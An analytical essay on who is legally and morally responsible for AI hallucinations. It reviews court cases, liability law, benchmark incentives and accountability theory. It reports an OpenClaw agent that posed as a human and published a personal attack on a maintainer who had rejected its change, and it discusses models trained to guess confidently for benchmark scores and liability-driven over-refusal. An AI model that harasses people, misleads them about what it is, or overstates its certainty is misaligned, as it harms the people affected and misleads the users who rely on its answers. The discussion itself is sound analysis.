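A developer might defend itself by arguing that nobody could have prevented the error. Under a widely used American test, from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. A claimant therefore has to show that a better design existed, not a perfect one, so the developer can't rebut the claim by proving that every model makes some errors.

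A rival model with far fewer errors is useful evidence for a claimant, and Google's Gemini 4 models give far fewer wrong answers than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A defendant could reply that a model released in autumn 2026 doesn't show what was possible in 2025. Anthropic could add that its model also gets more questions right, so a more cautious design would have been less useful. The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented this particular injury, which is hard when a model can give different answers to the same question.

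A claimant may do better to compare the product with a safer version of itself, such as one with a check that runs each question through the same model twice and withholds answers that differ, without changing the model's knowledge. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a New York University law clinic urged the judge to ask whether the company could have used an alternative design that avoided the harm, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). The judge decided the case on other grounds.

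American law also recognises that some products are "unavoidably unsafe". The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. A seller of such a product isn't strictly liable if it makes the product properly and warns of the dangers. Courts have applied this exception mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. A developer would struggle to extend it to a chatbot if a safer design was available.

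Product-liability rules were written for physical goods, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. At least one New York trial court has let such claims over a social media algorithm go forward against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

European law has a "development-risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to let a bottler use this defence after a hairline crack made a mineral-water bottle explode. The court held that the defence was unavailable because the danger was well known, even if no available method could catch every crack. On the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use it for hallucinations, even if it couldn't prevent them all, because researchers have documented them for years.

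In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) also argue that a known limit makes harm foreseeable. Their main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They imitate how that brief was drafted with a very small model that represents each kind of content by a few numbers. At each step, the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and picks the kind of content that best matches that average. After six correct passages in a row, it switches to a fabrication.

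The model's switch from correct argument to fabrication depends on the numbers Restrepo and colleagues chose. Correct argument is (0.8, 0) and fabrication is (0.9, 0.5), omitting a third number that is always zero. Correct argument therefore scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, when matched with fabrication but only 0.64 when matched with itself, so a long enough run of correct text is bound to end in a fabrication. If the 0.9 were 0.7, the model would never switch. Restrepo and colleagues call the model a deliberate simplification, and it is weak evidence about when real chatbots fail.

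Restrepo and colleagues' legal point, that errors are foreseeable, doesn't depend on the model, because developers already tell users to expect mistakes. OpenAI's warnings refer to the probabilistic nature of machine learning, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). A company that prints such a warning can hardly claim that it didn't foresee errors. For now, Restrepo and colleagues expect foreseeability to matter most for lawyers, who are responsible for whatever they sign. They say only that lawsuits against the companies selling the tools may become viable.

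### What courts have decided

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, but the airline refused a refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

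Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with that policy. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers needn't check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clear exclusion of liability would have protected it.

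The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The ruling's reasoning would still apply to any kind of chatbot, but the ruling is from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

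*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons for her ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. According to the ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer said they were considering their options, but Tedone's review a year later mentions no appeal.

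The ruling on fault matters most for the incentive to reduce errors. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could have protected the company from liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and didn't rebut the OpenAI expert who called its efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". A claimant who could point to a safer design would have a stronger case.

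In January 2026, Google showed users an AI Overview, a summary that appears with its search results, that described a Munich publishing house as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that ran subscription scams. None of the cited web pages linked the publisher to those companies, and the first didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May, a Munich court ordered Google to stop making most of the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

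German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that an overview is Google's own statement because it has its own wording and structure and, in this case, contained claims found in no source. They added that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusations. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

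*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges found that the overview gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, and said the feature would lose much of its value if people had to verify every answer. The order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

In China, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus and insisted that it was right. It then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. The court held that the promise didn't bind the company. It applied negligence rather than strict liability because it considered generative AI a service, without the stable quality standards of a product. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider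 Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the company had displayed clear warnings and used ordinary industry methods to improve accuracy, and that the user hadn't shown any loss. Neither side appealed.

Chinese companies have lost in court when their AI's false statements damaged someone's reputation. A court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI wrongly claimed that a lawyer had a criminal conviction, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). In June 2026 a Nanjing appeal court held an AI provider liable for a defamatory hallucination but didn't adopt strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). The two reports may concern the same case.

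The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for $15 million. He alleges that its AI tools invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a former wife. In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She has not found Google liable, because at this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could possibly win.

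Some of those allegations are based on the AI's own output. Starbuck reports that its responses included a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a system he accused of constant lying. The judge allowed the figure for now because it might be true, but it could easily be another hallucination.

Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements he is suing over appeared. If he proves that those people saw his letters and did nothing, the letters will count against Google. The ruling therefore gives developers more reason to deal with complaints promptly than to prevent the errors in the first place.

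| Case | Result | Weight given to warnings or links | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Airline paid for the error | A link to the correct policy was no defence | Small-claims decision |
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won | Warnings helped it on meaning and fault | Judgment without a trial |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Google must stop most of the claims | The chance to check links was no defence | Preliminary; Google said it would appeal |
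| Hangzhou chatbot user | Developer won | Clear warnings were part of reasonable care | Final |
| Starbuck v. Google | Not yet decided | The judge will consider them after seeing evidence | Evidence-gathering |

### Can a warning replace a precaution?

A warning costs almost nothing and doesn't change how often the model is wrong. If it were a complete defence, the developer in the first example would add one and save its $2 million. Goldman similarly writes that defamation lawsuits like Walters' would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat them.

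Warnings can still reduce harm. If they led users to catch half the errors in time, the harm would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. The precautions would then prevent only another $1.5 million in harm, less than their $2 million cost. But users would have to check 10,000 answers, and the developer doesn't pay for their time.

An article from the AEI, an American think tank, defends the Walters ruling, arguing that it encourages developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. This is true of only part of the ruling. The judge gave OpenAI credit for reducing errors in her finding on fault, but she based her finding on meaning on the warnings and on what Riehl knew. A developer could win on the second finding without having reduced errors. Tedone doubts that warnings will keep their force as people come to trust AI more and use it in their work.

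Courts can also weaken the incentive by comparing a developer only with its competitors. The Hangzhou court required general services to be as reliable as the market average, though it expected more in fields such as healthcare. Goldman observes that OpenAI's dominance lets it more or less set the industry standard by which courts will judge it. If most developers train their models to guess, a model that guesses could meet a standard based on the market average.

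American judges don't have to accept an industry's usual practices as reasonable. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand, who later proposed the cost test, held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

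### New rules in Europe, rival bills in America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Companies can't use contract terms to escape this liability.

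The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover lost reputation or purely financial loss, so neither the Munich publishers nor Moffatt could have used it. It may not cover every injury that follows from a false answer, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product, although a reader had been hurt. The newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives such advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

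In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. Claims for reputational and financial loss therefore still depend on each country's own law.

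Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs. The RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided they published information about how the tools worked and where they failed. The professional would then be left to pay for the tool's errors. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

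### Does liability reduce errors?

No one seems to have measured whether the threat of lawsuits lowers a language model's error rate. The closest evidence comes from older industries, and it is mixed.

Medicine has the most evidence on whether liability reduces errors. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between doctors' legal risk and the quality of care. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that preventable harm in hospitals became more common after American states capped malpractice damages.

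Doctors' response to liability may be a poor guide to how AI developers would respond. Insurance covers most of the damages doctors owe, and their premiums often depend more on their speciality than on their own record. Each doctor also sees few enough patients that a lawsuit can look like bad luck. A developer serves millions of people with the same model, so it can measure the model's error rate and change it for everyone at once. If the expected damages are large enough, developers should therefore respond more strongly than doctors do.

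Liability can also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing that age. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The same could happen with AI, since a law firm that can recover its losses from a developer has less reason to check the citations in its briefs.

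Insurers could turn the threat of lawsuits into a yearly premium that depends on how safe a system is, but many are still trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves a company to pay for errors itself, which strengthens its incentive to prevent them but may leave victims unpaid if the company goes bankrupt. Armilla, a Canadian company, took the opposite approach in 2025 with a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer that sells such a policy has to measure error rates, and can charge less when they are lower.

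Complaints and lawsuits have led companies to change their systems, but mostly in narrow ways. After Moffatt complained, Air Canada noted the misleading words to update its chatbot. Google told the Munich court that it had changed its system and the false overviews no longer appeared. The judges found this insufficient because the claims could return. A similar overview had appeared eight days after the publishers' first complaint. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025), Google said in reply to Starbuck that most of his complaints concerned hallucinations it had addressed in 2023.

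The crudest fix is to stop the model from naming the person. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Hood threatened to sue. By late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write his name. This prevented further defamation of Hood, but it didn't protect people with other names, and it also blocked true statements about him and anyone who shared his name.

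Claimants in these lawsuits seek narrow fixes. They want one falsehood to stop, and the Munich order covers only particular statements about particular publishers. Damages in such cases are also usually too small to justify spending on broader fixes. At C$650.88 per error, a C$2 million precaution would have to prevent more than 3,000 cases like Moffatt's to pay for itself.

### What liability can make worse

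A developer may have to pay damages when its model gives a wrong answer, but hardly anyone will sue it because the model withheld a right one. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model should then answer when its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. If the developer pays for all the harm but earns only a third of the value of a right answer, an error costs it nine times what a right answer earns. The developer will therefore set the threshold at 90%, and users will lose the answers with a 75% to 90% chance of being right, which would have done more good than harm on average.

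Doctors also apparently do some things to avoid lawsuits that have little benefit for patients. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military patients. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals could not sue over careless treatment, and the study found signs that this immunity cut spending on hospital care by about 5% without measurably harming patients. Adding "consult a professional" to every chatbot reply may likewise have little benefit for users.

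Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the first example, suppose each use is worth $600 to the people it helps, or $6 million in all. The system with precautions costs society $4 million, so it is worth having. But if the developer can charge only $300 per use, it takes in $3 million and loses $1 million under strict liability. It will withdraw the system or never launch it. Under negligence, it would make $1 million and keep the system on the market.

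American vaccine makers faced this problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several of them to stop production. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims and keep products on sale, but a charge on each use would reward a developer for making fewer errors only if it rose with the system's error rate.

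Legal costs weigh more heavily on small companies. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in the Walters case, which it won easily. Goldman warns that arguments over industry standards are expensive and could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Large companies can also spread the cost of a safety team over far more customers. Exempting small companies would be a poor solution, because a wrong drug dose is just as harmful when it comes from a small company.

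Many errors never reach a court. Suppose a chatbot sends 10 million people to shops that have closed, wasting five dollars' worth of each person's time. The total harm is $50 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over five dollars, and most of these people will have no record of what the chatbot told them. Class actions can combine small claims, but each member had a different conversation, so it's hard to prove that the same fault harmed them all. A regulator that measured error rates and charged developers accordingly wouldn't need to identify the victims.

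## Does blaming tests and rules excuse developers?

Critics object that blaming AI's unreliability on bad tests and weak rules excuses developers. Benchmark makers, auditors, lawmakers and judges could all do more to make AI systems reliable, but they don't build the systems.

A developer decides what to reward in training, which scores to announce and when to release a model. A benchmark can't change a model unless somebody at the company decides to aim for a higher score. Saying that "the benchmarks made the models guess" therefore shifts blame from the few companies that had control to a whole field, where nobody in particular is accountable.

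The objection is stronger because OpenAI staff wrote the best-known version of the argument about benchmarks. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) quotes their preprint's claim that "the root problem is the abundance of evaluations that are not aligned", meaning tests that reward something other than what users want. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", without mentioning that developers do the optimising. In OpenAI's post, they add that accuracy dominates "leaderboards and model cards". But a model card is a developer's description of its own model, so some of the pressure on developers comes from what they choose to publish.

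### How SimpleQA became an accuracy test

SimpleQA's makers, who also worked at OpenAI, tried to avoid rewarding guesses. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and wrote that an ideal model would attempt a question only if it was confident of the answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that people often use plain accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, "despite its authors' intentions".

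In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the November 2025 launch announcement, Google's executives reported a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a version of the SimpleQA test, and called it "great progress on factual accuracy". They wrote that the model could solve problems across many subjects "with a high degree of reliability", but gave no figure for wrong answers. The same model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%. SimpleQA's makers had provided a category for abstentions, and Google decided what to include in its announcement.

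OpenAI also can't easily claim that benchmarks misled it about what users want. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer below a correct answer but above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues.

### Who makes the objection

No critic seems to have published the whole objection under their own name, but parts of it appear in several people's remarks. Chris McKay, in *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, finds it striking how the argument "shifts responsibility" to incentives that the field created collectively, though he doesn't condemn the shift. Columbia Journalism Review covers the same research but emphasizes the companies' own role in training their models to be good test-takers as they pursue high scores.

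Alberto Romero, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames AI companies for delaying serious work on hallucination in their urge to beat their rivals. He still agrees with Kalai and colleagues that the problem is worth trying to fix. Readers were harsher in the comments. One comment calls the paper "a giant cope", slang for a comforting excuse, because it blames the evaluations instead of the technology. Another suggests that OpenAI should have admitted that its training methods weren't suitable for such a widely released product.

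Romero replied on The Algorithmic Bridge that he had kept to the paper's content because OpenAI has about 3,000 employees, who may disagree with one another. That is fair to the researchers, who may have had no say over any release. But a company's size can't always be a sufficient answer, because then no large company would have to explain its decisions.

### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996, long before chatbots. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, apply her analysis to machine learning. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly, and they are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She worried that computers would make it normal for nobody to step forward, and identified four barriers:

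- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose decision caused the harm.
- **Bugs.** People treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so nobody asks who made them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which can't answer for anything. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the profits from their software while their terms of service deny responsibility for the harm it does.

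The political scientist Dennis Thompson coined the phrase "the problem of many hands", according to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*. Machine learning spreads responsibility across more people. One group chooses the data, another designs the network, others train many candidate models, and somebody picks the "best" by a measure such as average accuracy. If the chosen model presents guesses as fact, the engineers can say they used the company's measure, and the company can say it used the industry's. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing harm through this process a solvable technical problem. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o supports this view, because the company traced the fault to particular decisions it had made.

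The barrier about bugs is closest to the dispute over hallucination. Nissenbaum complained that people accept bugs as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues grant that some machine learning errors are more plausibly inherent than ordinary programming mistakes, because the systems are statistical. But they add that once better tools for finding a bug exist, an error that everyone used to accept becomes a sign of carelessness. Kalai and colleagues' proof about birthdays fits this pattern, because the base model couldn't have avoided inventing a date, but developers now know several ways to stop the assistant from stating it.

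Cooper and colleagues also give an example of people in machine learning rejecting an excuse. Many researchers developed training methods that cope with biased data, rather than treating discrimination by algorithms as a bug or an unavoidable result of such data. They came to expect the same of other developers.

### Does the word "hallucination" hide anyone?

Three philosophers, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, think calling AI errors "hallucinations" protects companies. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they point out that someone who hallucinates has senses that usually work but have briefly failed. A chatbot produces human-sounding text by the same process whether the text is true or false, without trying to perceive anything. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk by someone who doesn't care whether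 it is true. They worry that describing the program as if it had a mind may shift blame away from its programmers and users.

They are right that "the model hallucinated" leaves out everyone who trained, sold or relied on the model. But "the model bullshitted" leaves them out too, and it also describes the program as a kind of person. InfoQ reports a similar complaint from a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who sees a marketing motive in the word "hallucination" and thinks wrong predictions from a predictive model shouldn't surprise anyone.

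There is little evidence that the word "hallucination" changes who gets the blame. Hicks, Humphries and Slater offer no experiment, and the courts in Munich and Nanjing held companies liable for falsehoods that lawyers and reporters routinely call hallucinations. Hicks and his colleagues also go too far in describing how chatbots work if they mean that nothing in a model separates true output from false. Naboulsi's probe found a signal that distinguishes invented citations from real ones, at least in one small model.

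### When there is no one to ask

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. It defines accountability as a relationship in which somebody has to explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Accountability fails if nobody is available to answer for the conduct.

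To build their framework, they searched an academic database, narrowed 472 results to 14 papers, and analysed 15 after following up citations. They then re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 concerned with AI's social effects. The framework lists 20 conditions that undermine accountability, each with a question for checking whether a particular system meets it.

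Several of the conditions concern excuses. In "blame deflection", companies use disclaimers, terms of service or product design to pass responsibility to someone else. One engineer interviewed compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, since a developer can say it only used someone else's component. A developer that blames a benchmark is doing much the same thing. Another, "discursive insulation", means presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern. Academic papers discussed this far more than the professionals did, with 27 coded passages against 4, while both discussed pressure for profit about equally.

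Nguyen and colleagues tried their questions on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents on a personal computer. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Its accounts made it look like a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

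The researchers acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, and it is a poor model for most disputes about hallucination. When ChatGPT invents the meaning of PGGB, it is clear which company to ask. The interviews also came from an earlier project with a different purpose, and one researcher coded all 27, although the whole team discussed the results.

Nguyen and colleagues also use "impossible" only to mean impossible under the current arrangement. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would have completely changed the OpenClaw case. The only problem they consider unfixable is that the AI itself can't be held accountable, because it can't experience punishment or remorse. In such cases they recommend making people pay regardless of fault, or restricting where the system can operate. A company therefore can't use the study to argue that nobody should answer for its products.

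### Does an explanation excuse anyone?

Suppose hospital managers start sending patients home too early because a league table ranks hospitals by how quickly they discharge people. The table's publishers should change it, but the managers knew that sick patients need care and could have kept them in. Kalai and colleagues can likewise argue that benchmarks explain developers' choices and should be changed, without excusing the developers.

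An explanation excuses people if it shows they couldn't have known about a problem or couldn't have done anything about it. Developers can't say they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues trace the practice of penalising errors to 1970 work on machine recognition, and OpenAI's own researchers warned against overconfident guessing when they released SimpleQA.

Developers could also have acted, for example by adding the two-answer check from the *Nature* experiment. The table shows how the check changed the SimpleQA results of models from four companies when the models were given no instructions about scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the average scores that Kalai and colleagues published, so they could be off by a point or two.

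| Company's model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| xAI | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, OpenAI's model gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Google's model had the worst trade-off, with 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. Even that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The check makes each answer slower and more expensive, but companies could have used it without waiting for benchmarks to change.

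People often confuse explanations with excuses, though the hospital example makes them look easy to separate. Nissenbaum observed that once people find one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate what other people contributed to it. "Benchmarks reward guessing" is true and easy to repeat, and a reader who remembers only that may never ask who pursued high scores. Researchers who work for a developer could guard against this by naming the developer's decisions alongside the benchmark's rules.

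### Sharing blame without shrinking it

Benchmark makers can be at fault for ignoring errors without reducing the fault of a company that trains its model to guess. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is responsible for the whole loss. Cooper and colleagues likewise write that, in principle, all of the "many hands" involved could be accountable.

This applies to blame but not to damages, which a victim can collect only once, so a court has to decide who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and notes that Nissenbaum was concerned with who must answer for a harm. A company can owe the public an explanation for a false answer even if it caused no financial loss.

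Sharing responsibility among a dozen organisations also carries a practical danger, because each can wait for the others to fix the problem. But looking for a single culprit, as NEBHE points out, can make a scapegoat of one person and leave the faulty system in place. A sensible compromise is to expect the most from those with the most control. A university researcher who wrote a benchmark can change its scoring but can't retrain Gemini, whereas Google can do that and also stop advertising the benchmark.

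### Is competition a defence?

Developers can fairly say that caution drives customers away. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who wrote, about how often gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on SimpleQA, "Nobody would use something that did that". A company whose models abstain more than its rivals' may also fall in the rankings, and it can't change most leaderboards by itself.

But competition didn't force every company to make the same choice. In the table above, Anthropic's model abstained on about a third of the questions and Google's on about one in a hundred, although both companies faced the same leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the models or equalise their costs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic's model also had the lowest accuracy, the penalty developers fear.

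Another result in *Nature* suggests that developers can avoid part of that penalty. When Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's questions to the two small OpenAI models without further instructions, the cautious one got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, the cautious one got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%. A developer could therefore sell a model that abstains and still publish a competitive accuracy score, as long as it disclosed the instruction to guess. This wouldn't help on leaderboards whose owners write their own instructions.

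Competitive pressure may make a developer's decision less blameworthy, but only in proportion to the harm the developer would have suffered by refusing. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has a complete excuse. A company that might lose a few places on a leaderboard has a weak excuse, especially if its model gives advice about medicines, while a small firm that would go bankrupt has a better one, though it would still owe its customers a warning.

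### What a known cause demands

Kalai and colleagues' argument leaves developers with less of an excuse. If hallucination were a mystery, a company could say it was waiting for a scientific solution. Once its own researchers have named a cause and a remedy, the company has to use the remedy or explain why it hasn't.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience rose sharply with GPT-5.5, released about seven months after the preprint, and has since fallen most of the way back. The newer models also answered more questions correctly, so the rates don't mean that OpenAI ignored the research. But given its own account of why models guess, OpenAI owes the public a better explanation for GPT-5.5 than for the models it released before the preprint.

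Kalai and colleagues say that the main benchmarks have to change, which seems to mean that benchmark makers must act first. A developer that agrees would still have a poor excuse for waiting, because it controls its own internal tests and can add error penalties to them today. If some other cause turns out to matter more than leaderboards, such as human raters who prefer confident answers, developers will have to deal with that instead.

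The objection therefore holds against anyone who blames benchmarks alone. It doesn't refute the claim that binary grading rewards guessing, which could be true even if OpenAI had bad motives for publishing it.

### Inevitability can be an excuse too

People who reject OpenAI's explanation often say that hallucination is simply what language models do. Russ Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, compares a language model to a 3D printer, which can make a detailed object but can't tell whether it is fit for use. He argues that engineers train language models to produce fluent text, so nobody should expect them to distinguish true statements from false ones. InfoQ cites a similar view from Rebecca Parsons of the software consultancy ThoughtWorks, who holds that everything a language model produces is a hallucination and that people find some of it useful.

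Abbott's argument could help AI companies, though he isn't defending them. If nobody should expect true statements from a language model, then a lawyer who files invented citations is solely to blame. Cooper and colleagues call this treating "the human user as scapegoat". Their example is Tesla, whose "AutoPilot" feature led to accidents that the company could blame on drivers' misuse.

A company can use a mathematical result to deflect blame, just as it can blame a careless user. Northpointe sold a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When journalists reported that the tool was biased, the company pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and chose one by which its tool showed no bias. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but Northpointe was still responsible for choosing one and for selling the tool.

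Cooper and colleagues also imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. If it does worse, they can call the extra misses a bug. Either way, nobody has to answer to the patient whose tumour was missed. Yet people decided that 94% was good enough, when they could instead have spent longer on training or sent doubtful scans to a doctor.

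Someone who knows about a system's limit is responsible for using the system despite it. If Abbott is right about the printer, a company that sells it as a tester of aircraft parts has done something wrong, and the printer's limits make that wrong worse. Google's executives promised "a high degree of reliability" in the same announcement that reported a factual accuracy of 72.1%, so they can't also tell customers that nobody should have expected the truth.

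This doesn't make a company guilty of every error. Carmakers know that some of their cars will crash, and most people don't think they should stop making cars. A developer that releases a model with a known limit has to show that the benefits were worth the expected harm, that it didn't skip a cheap precaution, and that it told users how often the model is wrong. If it can, a particular error may be nobody's fault, though there can still be reasons to make the company pay for the harm.

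Leaving the checking to users is sometimes fair. A programmer can run the code that a model wrote, and usually expects to. But if a million people each spend two minutes checking an answer, they spend about 33,000 hours in total, and most of them are worse at checking than the developer would be. Jake Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of Air Canada's website contradicted another.

### What each view asks of people

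The three positions in this dispute lead to different demands.

| | Tests and accountability are at fault | The limit is inherent | Developers chose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Penalise errors in their own tests and publish error rates | Add outside checks, and keep models away from work where errors do serious harm | Hold back a model that guesses too often, whatever its ranking |
| Deployers | Compare error rates before buying | Restrict what the system can do, and pay people to check it | Refuse contracts that leave them with the cost of the developer's errors |
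| Benchmark makers | Deduct points for errors and state the penalty | Test whole systems, including their outside checks | Report errors separately, so that companies can't hide them |
| Regulators | Require independent audits against a clear standard | Ban some uses, or make someone pay regardless of fault | Investigate who approved a release and what they knew |
| Users | Look at error rates as well as accuracy | Check every answer that matters | Complain, sue or switch to a competitor |

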